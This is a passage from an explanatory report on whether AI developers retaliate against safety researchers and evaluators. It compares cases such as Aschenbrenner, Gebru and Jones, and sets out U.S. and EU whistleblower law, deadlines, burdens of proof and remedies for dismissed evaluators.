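A letter from individual members of Congress can't compel OpenAI to answer, but California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission have stronger powers. Nolan reports that the attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the time of the dismissals, and that the commission opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. Those inquiries concern cybersecurity incidents and safety practices, not why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, though they could turn up relevant records.

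### Aschenbrenner, Gebru and Jones

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 is the closest precedent. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported it at the time. That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against foreign spies, shared it with board members after a security incident, and received a formal warning for sharing it. He said the alleged leak was a document about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. He also said that such sharing was normal at the time, and that OpenAI told him the security memo was why it had dismissed him instead of warning him again.

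If OpenAI did say that, it would be unusually direct evidence of retaliation. But this is Aschenbrenner's account, and OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Notes of the dismissal meeting could show who is right.

The similarity to Balesni's case can support either side, because OpenAI may use its confidentiality rules against people who criticise its safety, or its safety researchers may repeatedly misjudge what they can share. Aschenbrenner's dismissal also gave later staff some warning that removing sensitive details from a document might not be enough to make it acceptable to share. A developer that had learned from the dispute would have written down who could approve such documents.

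Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and wrote that if Google would not tell her, she would agree a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. Google replied the next day that it was accepting her resignation immediately, citing her email to colleagues. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

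Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, said that a paper Timnit Gebru co-wrote had arrived too late for proper review and ignored relevant research. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, responded that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. Such a comparison can expose a pretext, but one researcher's experience doesn't establish how Google treated everyone else. The comparison also bears more on the dispute over the paper than on the email Google cited as its reason for ending her employment immediately.

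Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, kept his job after raising concerns about DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. In December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way around the model's safeguards, then published a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Jones said Microsoft's lawyers told him, through his manager, to delete the letter. He did, and he said the lawyers never sent the explanation they had promised. In early 2024 he wrote to members of Congress, Washington state's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission.

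OpenAI said the technique he had found didn't bypass its safety systems, and Microsoft said it had recommended that he use its internal channels. Microsoft had a plausible reason to stop an employee from publicising an unfixed flaw in a partner's product. That would have justified removing the technical details, but not necessarily the whole letter. Microsoft later blocked some of the prompts he had criticised, which suggests at least part of his concern was sound.

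| Sign | Aschenbrenner | Gebru | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the employer know about the criticism? | Yes; he says it gave him a warning | Yes | Yes |
| Time from criticism to action | Months after the memo | A day after the email to colleagues | Soon after the public letter |
| Was the rule clear? | Disputed | Disputed | The lawyers didn't explain it, he says |
| How did the employer treat others? | It dismissed a second researcher at the same time; other cases unknown | Le Roux described a more lenient review | Unknown |
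| Did the reasons change? | OpenAI cited leaking; he says it also cited the memo | Google called it a resignation but also criticised her conduct | He received no detailed reason |
| Was there a chance to answer? | Investigators questioned him | She asked for the reviewers' identities and didn't get them | He says his questions went unanswered |

### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

Benjamin De Kraker left xAI in February 2025 after posting a personal ranking of AI models for coding that placed xAI's forthcoming Grok 3 below several OpenAI models. He said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, because it disclosed that Grok 3 existed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had already talked about Grok 3 in public. A rule against repeating the chief executive's public statements is easy to enforce selectively, but a company can also have an ordinary commercial reason to stop employees from ranking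 its unreleased product.

Robert Gruendel, who led product safety at the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He alleged that tests had shown its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that Figure dismissed him days after his most direct written complaints. According to the lawsuit, Figure first cited a change in business direction. A spokesperson later said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If Figure did give both reasons, this is a clearer change of explanation than anything in OpenAI's public statements about Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Old performance reviews could help show which reason was real.

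In February 2026 OpenAI was in a dispute over another dismissal, that of a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO, an American radio station, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The alleged misconduct is unrelated to her safety concern. An investigator would need the colleague's complaint and its date, and would have to take the complaint seriously, since a company's critics can also mistreat their colleagues.

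These cases can't show how often developers retaliate. They reached the press mostly because the employee spoke out, and they leave out people who accepted a settlement or agreed with the company's decision.

### Why outsiders can't tell misconduct from pretext

A developer's claim that an evaluator "mishandled sensitive information" shouldn't change an outsider's opinion much, because the developer is about equally likely to say this whether the leak was real or invented. A developer that has caught someone leaking a model design can't publish the design to prove it, and one that has invented the leak can give the same explanation for not offering proof.

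Confidentiality can also keep the accused from showing evidence in their defense. If Balesni published the documents he shared, to show that they were harmless, he might commit the breach he denies. But someone who had leaked secrets could also cite confidentiality as a reason not to show the evidence. The recipients may not be free to speak either. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

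Outsiders could judge Gebru's case better because her email to colleagues and Google's reply both became public. They still disagreed about whether she had resigned, but they could argue about the actual words. These documents contained few technical secrets, though, and a developer can't always be as open when the documents contain more.

Developers and evaluators can prevent many of these disputes by keeping a written record of what staff may share. Before an outside investigation starts, the developer should name the people who can approve disclosures, list the topics they have cleared, and provide a channel that keeps messages. An employee who is unsure can then ask there and get a dated answer. This would protect the employee and the developer if either made false claims about what had been approved. Asking for approval might slow down conversations that need to be quick, so the developer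 should approve routine technical questions in advance.

### Did colleagues fall silent?

Most of the evidence that the October dismissals silenced other OpenAI staff is testimony from the three people who were dismissed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak and to work as they had before. They were well placed to hear this from friends, but they also had an interest in showing that their dismissals had done harm.

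There is some evidence of continuing debate. Forlini said the argument was taking place inside OpenAI as well as on social media, and the research leader's memo of 7 October suggests that staff wanted an explanation. OpenAI employees had also been outspoken before the dismissals. According to the letter, 394 of them had signed the petition for pacing AI development. If fewer signed a similar petition now, that could mean employees had become less willing to speak out, but it could also mean that they had changed their minds or left.

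The number of staff who leave is a poor measure of how many are staying silent. Fortune (2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Some of them may have left because they couldn't speak freely, but Kokotajlo became a much more public critic after leaving.

A dismissal can also provoke protest. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and the pressure on Jones didn't stop him from writing to regulators. But a researcher who signs a petition alongside hundreds of colleagues might still leave an awkward result out of a message to METR that carries only their own name.

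Embedded evaluators could detect that kind of caution by anonymously surveying safety staff at several developers every few months. Suppose the share of staff who had raised a serious concern in the previous quarter fell from 20% to 12% at the developer that dismissed someone, and from 20% to 18% at the others. The extra fall of six percentage points could be due to fear, or to the developer having fixed more of its problems.

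Even a clear fall wouldn't prove the dismissal was retaliation, since justified dismissals can frighten staff too. A developer confident in its decision should therefore tell remaining staff which rule their colleague broke and what they can still safely do, even if it can't show them the evidence.

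## Bringing a retaliation claim: proof, deadlines and results

A dismissed evaluator who thinks the developer's stated reason is a pretext can ask a court or a government agency to decide. For example, a biologist might warn California's attorney general about a model, and three weeks later the developer might dismiss the biologist for copying a test record. The biologist would have to show that the warning helped cause the dismissal. The developer would then have to show that it would have dismissed the biologist even without the warning.

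### Keeping evidence without breaking another rule

The biologist should write down what happened on the day of the dismissal, with names and dates. It is usually safe to keep papers the developer gave them personally, such as the employment contract, equity documents, performance reviews and the dismissal letter.

Test results, code and colleagues' emails should stay with the developer. The biologist can list the relevant items and who holds each one, and a lawyer can then demand that the developer preserve them. Courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

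Deleting the copy on the home laptop could look like destroying evidence, and sending it to a friend would be a second breach, so the biologist should leave it alone and ask a lawyer what to do. The biologist could also lose most of the compensation by taking more files. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age-discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on misconduct that an employer discovers only after dismissing someone. If the misconduct would have justified dismissal by itself, the employee normally can't get the job back, and back pay stops on the date of the discovery.

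The developer may offer the evaluator severance pay in return for a promise not to sue. Signing usually ends the claim, so the evaluator's lawyer should see the offer first.

### Deadlines, burdens and remedies

The table lists the main laws a dismissed employee might use. Sarbanes-Oxley protects an evaluator only if they reported suspected fraud on shareholders or a breach of securities rules, and it mainly covers listed companies.

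| Law | Deadline | What the employee must show | What the employer must then show | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None stated; probably three years for a lawsuit | The report was a contributing factor | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons | Court orders and legal fees, plus remedies under other state laws |
| California's general whistleblower law | Usually three years for a lawsuit, one year for a complaint to the state Labor Commissioner | The same | The same | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
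| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 days | The same | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, other losses and legal fees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Set by each country | They made a protected report and suffered harm | That it had properly justified grounds | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |

The Sarbanes-Oxley deadline in the U.S. Code is easy to miss. An employee has 180 days to file, counted from the violation or from when they became aware of it, so someone who spends six months negotiating with the developer may lose the claim. Some deadlines are shorter, such as the 30 days that National Law Review reports for retaliation over ordinary workplace safety complaints. That limit could matter to an evaluator who reported a hazard in the developer's laboratory.

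*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) doesn't list damages among its remedies. A lawyer would therefore probably add a claim for wrongful dismissal against public policy, which normally has a two-year deadline, and a claim under the general law if the biologist also reported a suspected violation. California presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report that the general law protects. The employer can rebut the presumption, but it would help the biologist, who lost the job after three weeks.

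The EU's rule on causation is the most favorable to employees. They don't have to prove any link between the report and the punishment, because the court presumes one. But the Directive doesn't require the employer's evidence to be "clear and convincing".

### What forced arbitration changes

Many American employers make new staff agree to take any dispute to a private arbitrator. The arbitrator should apply the same burdens of proof as a court, but the employee loses the right to a jury, usually gets fewer of the employer's documents, and has little chance of appeal. The hearing is private, so colleagues may never learn that the developer punished someone unlawfully.

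Sarbanes-Oxley voids pre-dispute arbitration agreements for claims under that law, and the EU Directive doesn't let them limit its protections. SB 53 doesn't ban them, and federal arbitration law would probably override such a ban. An evaluator with claims under both SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley could therefore have to argue about the same dismissal before an arbitrator and a judge.

An arbitration agreement generally doesn't stop the Labor Commissioner from investigating, because the state didn't sign it. California courts can also issue temporary orders while an arbitration is pending, if the arbitrator's decision might otherwise come too late to help. Arbitration is often faster than a lawsuit, which may suit an evaluator who mainly wants compensation.

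### Murray v. UBS and the "contributing factor" test

Trevor Murray's job at the bank UBS was much like an evaluator's. He wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for customers, and regulations required him to certify that his reports were independent and gave his own views. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) describes how two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to support their business strategies. He reported this to his supervisor, who told him not to alienate the desk and to write what the business wanted. The supervisor later recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong review.

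UBS dismissed Murray in early 2012. It blamed a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025). A jury found for Murray in 2017. Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation Part One* lists the award as $653,300 in back pay, $250,000 for non-financial harm, and about $1.77 million in legal fees and costs, nearly twice the other two amounts combined.

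The Second Circuit appeals court overturned the verdict in 2022 because the judge hadn't told jurors that Murray had to prove intentional retaliation (Bloomberg Tax, *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal*, 2022). The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2024. Whistleblowers don't have to prove "retaliatory intent", which the Court treated as something like hostility. They only have to show that their report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer must then prove that it would have taken the same action against an otherwise identical employee who had made no report.

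This matters to evaluators because a manager can retaliate without holding a grudge. An executive may like the biologist and still decide that the next launch would go more smoothly if someone else ran the tests.

Murray's case went back to the Second Circuit, which threw out the verdict again in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the dismissal. Two of the three appeals judges held that this was too broad, because the whistleblower's report must actually help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing has affected how the dismissal happened, but may not have helped cause it.

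Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) argued that eight other appeals courts accept the broader definition. The Second Circuit's list of looser rulings includes one from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but the Second Circuit noted that none of those rulings had considered whether the phrase belonged in a jury instruction. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time. The disagreement matters most to evaluators whose only evidence is timing. An email in which a manager complains about the report and suggests dismissing the evaluator should satisfy either definition.

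State courts don't have to follow *Murray* when they interpret SB 53, but they will probably take it seriously because the two statutes have similar wording. California's Supreme Court had already confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022) that, under the state's general whistleblower law, employees need to show only that their whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the employer's action against them.

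### The same facts under a stricter test

Retaliation claims under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, use a "but-for" test. The employee has to prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the complaint.

Suppose a jury thinks there is a 70% chance that the biologist's warning played some part in the dismissal, and a 60% chance that the developer would have dismissed the biologist for the copying alone. The biologist wins under the contributing-factor test, because 70% is more likely than not and 60% falls short of clear and convincing evidence, which judges often describe as "highly probable". The biologist loses under the but-for test, because there is only a 40% chance that the warning made the difference.

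Under the contributing-factor test, the developer would have a strong defence if it had dismissed nine of the last ten people who did similar copying. If it had dismissed three and warned the other seven, it would struggle to convince a jury that it would have dismissed the biologist for the copying alone.

### How Sarbanes-Oxley complaints end

A Sarbanes-Oxley claim starts with a complaint to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates retaliation under 25 federal laws. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* describes the usual steps. An investigator screens the complaint, asks the employer for its position and lets the employee reply. The investigator may then interview witnesses and offer mediation before writing a conclusion. In a Sarbanes-Oxley case, either side can object to the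 result and ask for a hearing before one of the department's judges. If the department has not issued a final decision after 180 days, the employee can move the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

These are the combined outcomes for the fiscal years 2018 to 2023, from OSHA's statistics:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found that the complaint had merit | 9 | 1% |
| Settled | 156 | 19% |
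| Dismissed | 466 | 58% |
| Employee moved the case to court | 89 | 11% |
| Withdrawn | 83 | 10% |
| Total | 803 | |

About one complaint in five therefore ended in a settlement or a finding for the employee. The rest weren't necessarily false. The statistics don't give settlement amounts, so some settlements may have been poor. Employees with strong cases may also settle early or go to court, which would make the 1% look worse than it is.

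Success rates were already low in the law's first three years. Richard Moberly (2007) found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* that 3.6% of employees won at this first stage during that period. He blamed decision-makers who read the law's coverage narrowly and investigators who misapplied the burden of proof. An evaluator should therefore check with a lawyer that the law covers the employer, the report and its recipient before spending much on proving a motive.

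Cases also move slowly. Investigations took an average of 279 days to close in early 2020, up from 238 in an earlier audit, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. In an audit of the region that includes California, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021) found that 88% of sampled cases had overrun their legal time limits, by an average of 634 days, and that 96% lacked at least one essential part of an investigation.

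According to OSHA, the average age of open cases fell from 187 days in the 2024 fiscal year to 151 in 2025, though this isn't the time that cases take to finish. The whistleblower programme's staff has shrunk from 145 in 2023 to 114 now. OSHA has proposed moving Sarbanes-Oxley cases to a new Office of Civil Rights, but it isn't clear whether that would speed them up.

### Seven days to launch, years to judgment

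Suppose the developer had dismissed the biologist the day after the warning and seven days before the launch. Sarbanes-Oxley would apply because the developer's shares are publicly traded and the biologist had also told a manager that the company was misleading shareholders about the model.

| Time after dismissal | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The biologist files a complaint with OSHA and asks a California court for a temporary order |
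| Day 7 | The developer releases the model |
| Day 61 | OSHA's 60-day limit for investigating passes |
| Day 181 | The biologist can move the case to federal court |
| Day 280 | OSHA finishes, if it takes the 2020 average |
| More than five years | A jury decides, if the case takes as long as Murray's |
| Nearly 14 years | The Supreme Court turns away the last appeal, as it did Murray's |

An average investigation would last about 40 times as long as the wait for the launch. If the biologist eventually wins, the developer will have to pay compensation, but customers will have been using the model for years by then. A lawsuit may make the test result public, though a judge can seal documents that contain trade secrets or hazardous biology. Having to pay might still deter the developer from dismissing the next evaluator, but it wouldn't get this finding to anyone who could delay the launch.

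Interim reinstatement, which puts the employee back in the job while the case continues, partly addresses the problem of delay. SB 53 lets an employee ask for a temporary order by showing "reasonable cause" to believe that the developer broke the law, a much lower standard than the one for winning the case. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff. The order stays in force while the developer appeals, so an appeal doesn't delay the employee's return.

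A court can hear an urgent request within days, so the biologist might get an order before the launch. But a judge may hesitate to restore access to sensitive systems for someone accused of copying files, and SB 53 still allows discipline for unrelated conduct. The biologist could ask for a narrower order that continues their salary, preserves the test record, and leaves them free to answer the attorney general's questions. Even full reinstatement wouldn't stop the release, but it would at least give colleagues a reason to think they could report the same problem and keep their jobs.

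Under Sarbanes-Oxley, OSHA can also order immediate reinstatement when it finds merit in a complaint, even if the employer objects. OSHA made only nine merit findings in six years, so few people benefit. In Britain, a dismissed whistleblower can ask a tribunal for interim relief, but only within seven days of the dismissal, so an evaluator there needs a lawyer almost at once.

An evaluator who expects dismissal should therefore get the finding to the board and a protected recipient before worrying about a claim.

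### When an outside evaluator loses a contract

An outside organisation usually has to rely on its contract. If the developer ended the agreement early or broke a promise not to retaliate, the organisation can sue for the money it lost. If the developer let the agreement lapse and had made no such promise, the organisation probably has no claim in the United States. In the EU, it may be able to claim compensation under the Directive if someone on its staff reported a breach of EU law.

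The evaluator's staff may have a separate claim against their own employer. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. A tester who reported shareholder fraud might therefore be able to sue an evaluation firm that dismissed them under pressure from a developer. The firm itself would find it much harder to use this law to challenge a developer's decision to drop it, because the law protects individuals' employment.

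Contract claims also lack the favourable burden of proof that whistleblower laws give employees, and most of the relevant documents are in the developer's hands. The two sides can change the burden of proof when they sign the contract, by adding a paragraph like this one to the model publication clause:

> If the Developer ends or declines to renew this agreement, or substantially reduces access, within twelve months of a report, it must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the report. If it cannot, it must pay the Evaluator [six months' fees, or a fixed sum if there are no fees]. An arbitrator chosen at signing decides within thirty days, and the Evaluator may publish the decision.

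For the hypothetical evaluator with the $3.6 million contract, six months' fees would be $1.8 million, enough to fund the twelve jobs while it looked for other work. The sum should be a reasonable estimate of the loss, because American courts can refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment. A fixed sum matters for evaluators such as METR that take no payment, because they would have no lost income to claim and a court is unlikely to force a developer to keep giving them access. Arbitration helps the evaluator here because it agreed to the arbitrator and the deadline, and nothing has to stay secret.

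### What happens to whistleblowers' careers

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names were known, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. These cases were major scandals, and the figure relies partly on the employees' own allegations.

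Broader surveys give lower figures. In a 1992 survey of federal employees by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, about 37% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered or been threatened with retaliation. Government workers have more job security than most, and many had presumably reported smaller problems. Neither study measured the lasting harm from reporting, which would require tracking whistleblowers for many years and comparing them with similar colleagues who kept quiet.

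AI evaluators may lose more than the average claimant, because so few frontier developers could hire them. They can also move to evaluation nonprofits, government institutes or universities, but usually for less money. A court awarding lost pay would have to value private-company shares that might be worth ten times as much, or nothing, by the time the case ends.

### Do rewards and protections work?

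The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Dyck and colleagues found some evidence that rewards bring more people forward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, compared with 14% in other industries. But fraud may also be easier for ordinary staff to see in health care.

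*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) used a better comparison. Some companies were already exposed to state reward laws when the SEC's programme began, so the programme should have changed less for them. Fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Nobody can observe undetected fraud directly, so this estimate depends on how well the researchers' measures capture it. The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

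Complaints may have an effect even when the employee loses. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Jaron Wilde, 2017) compared companies whose employees had filed Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints with similar companies. Those with complaints became less likely to misreport their accounts over the following years, relative to the comparison group. Some would probably have improved anyway, for instance because regulators or auditors were already paying attention.

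Stronger protection can also attract false reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants played employees, managers and prosecutors. When protection was easy to get, people made more reports, both true and false. The false ones made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Requiring some factual basis for protection reduced the problem. The participants played for small sums and weren't risking their careers, but the result supports SB 53's requirement of "reasonable cause" for protection.

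Whistleblower rewards would be hard to adapt to dangerous capabilities because they come out of penalties. SB 53 offers no reward and caps its penalties at $1 million per violation. Even 30% of the maximum would be $300,000, much less than the $1 million in shares a departing evaluator might forfeit. And if the model is dangerous but the developer has broken no law, there is no penalty to draw on. A fund that paid legal costs and a year's salary to evaluators with a credible claim would be more useful, because it could pay before anyone had won a case.
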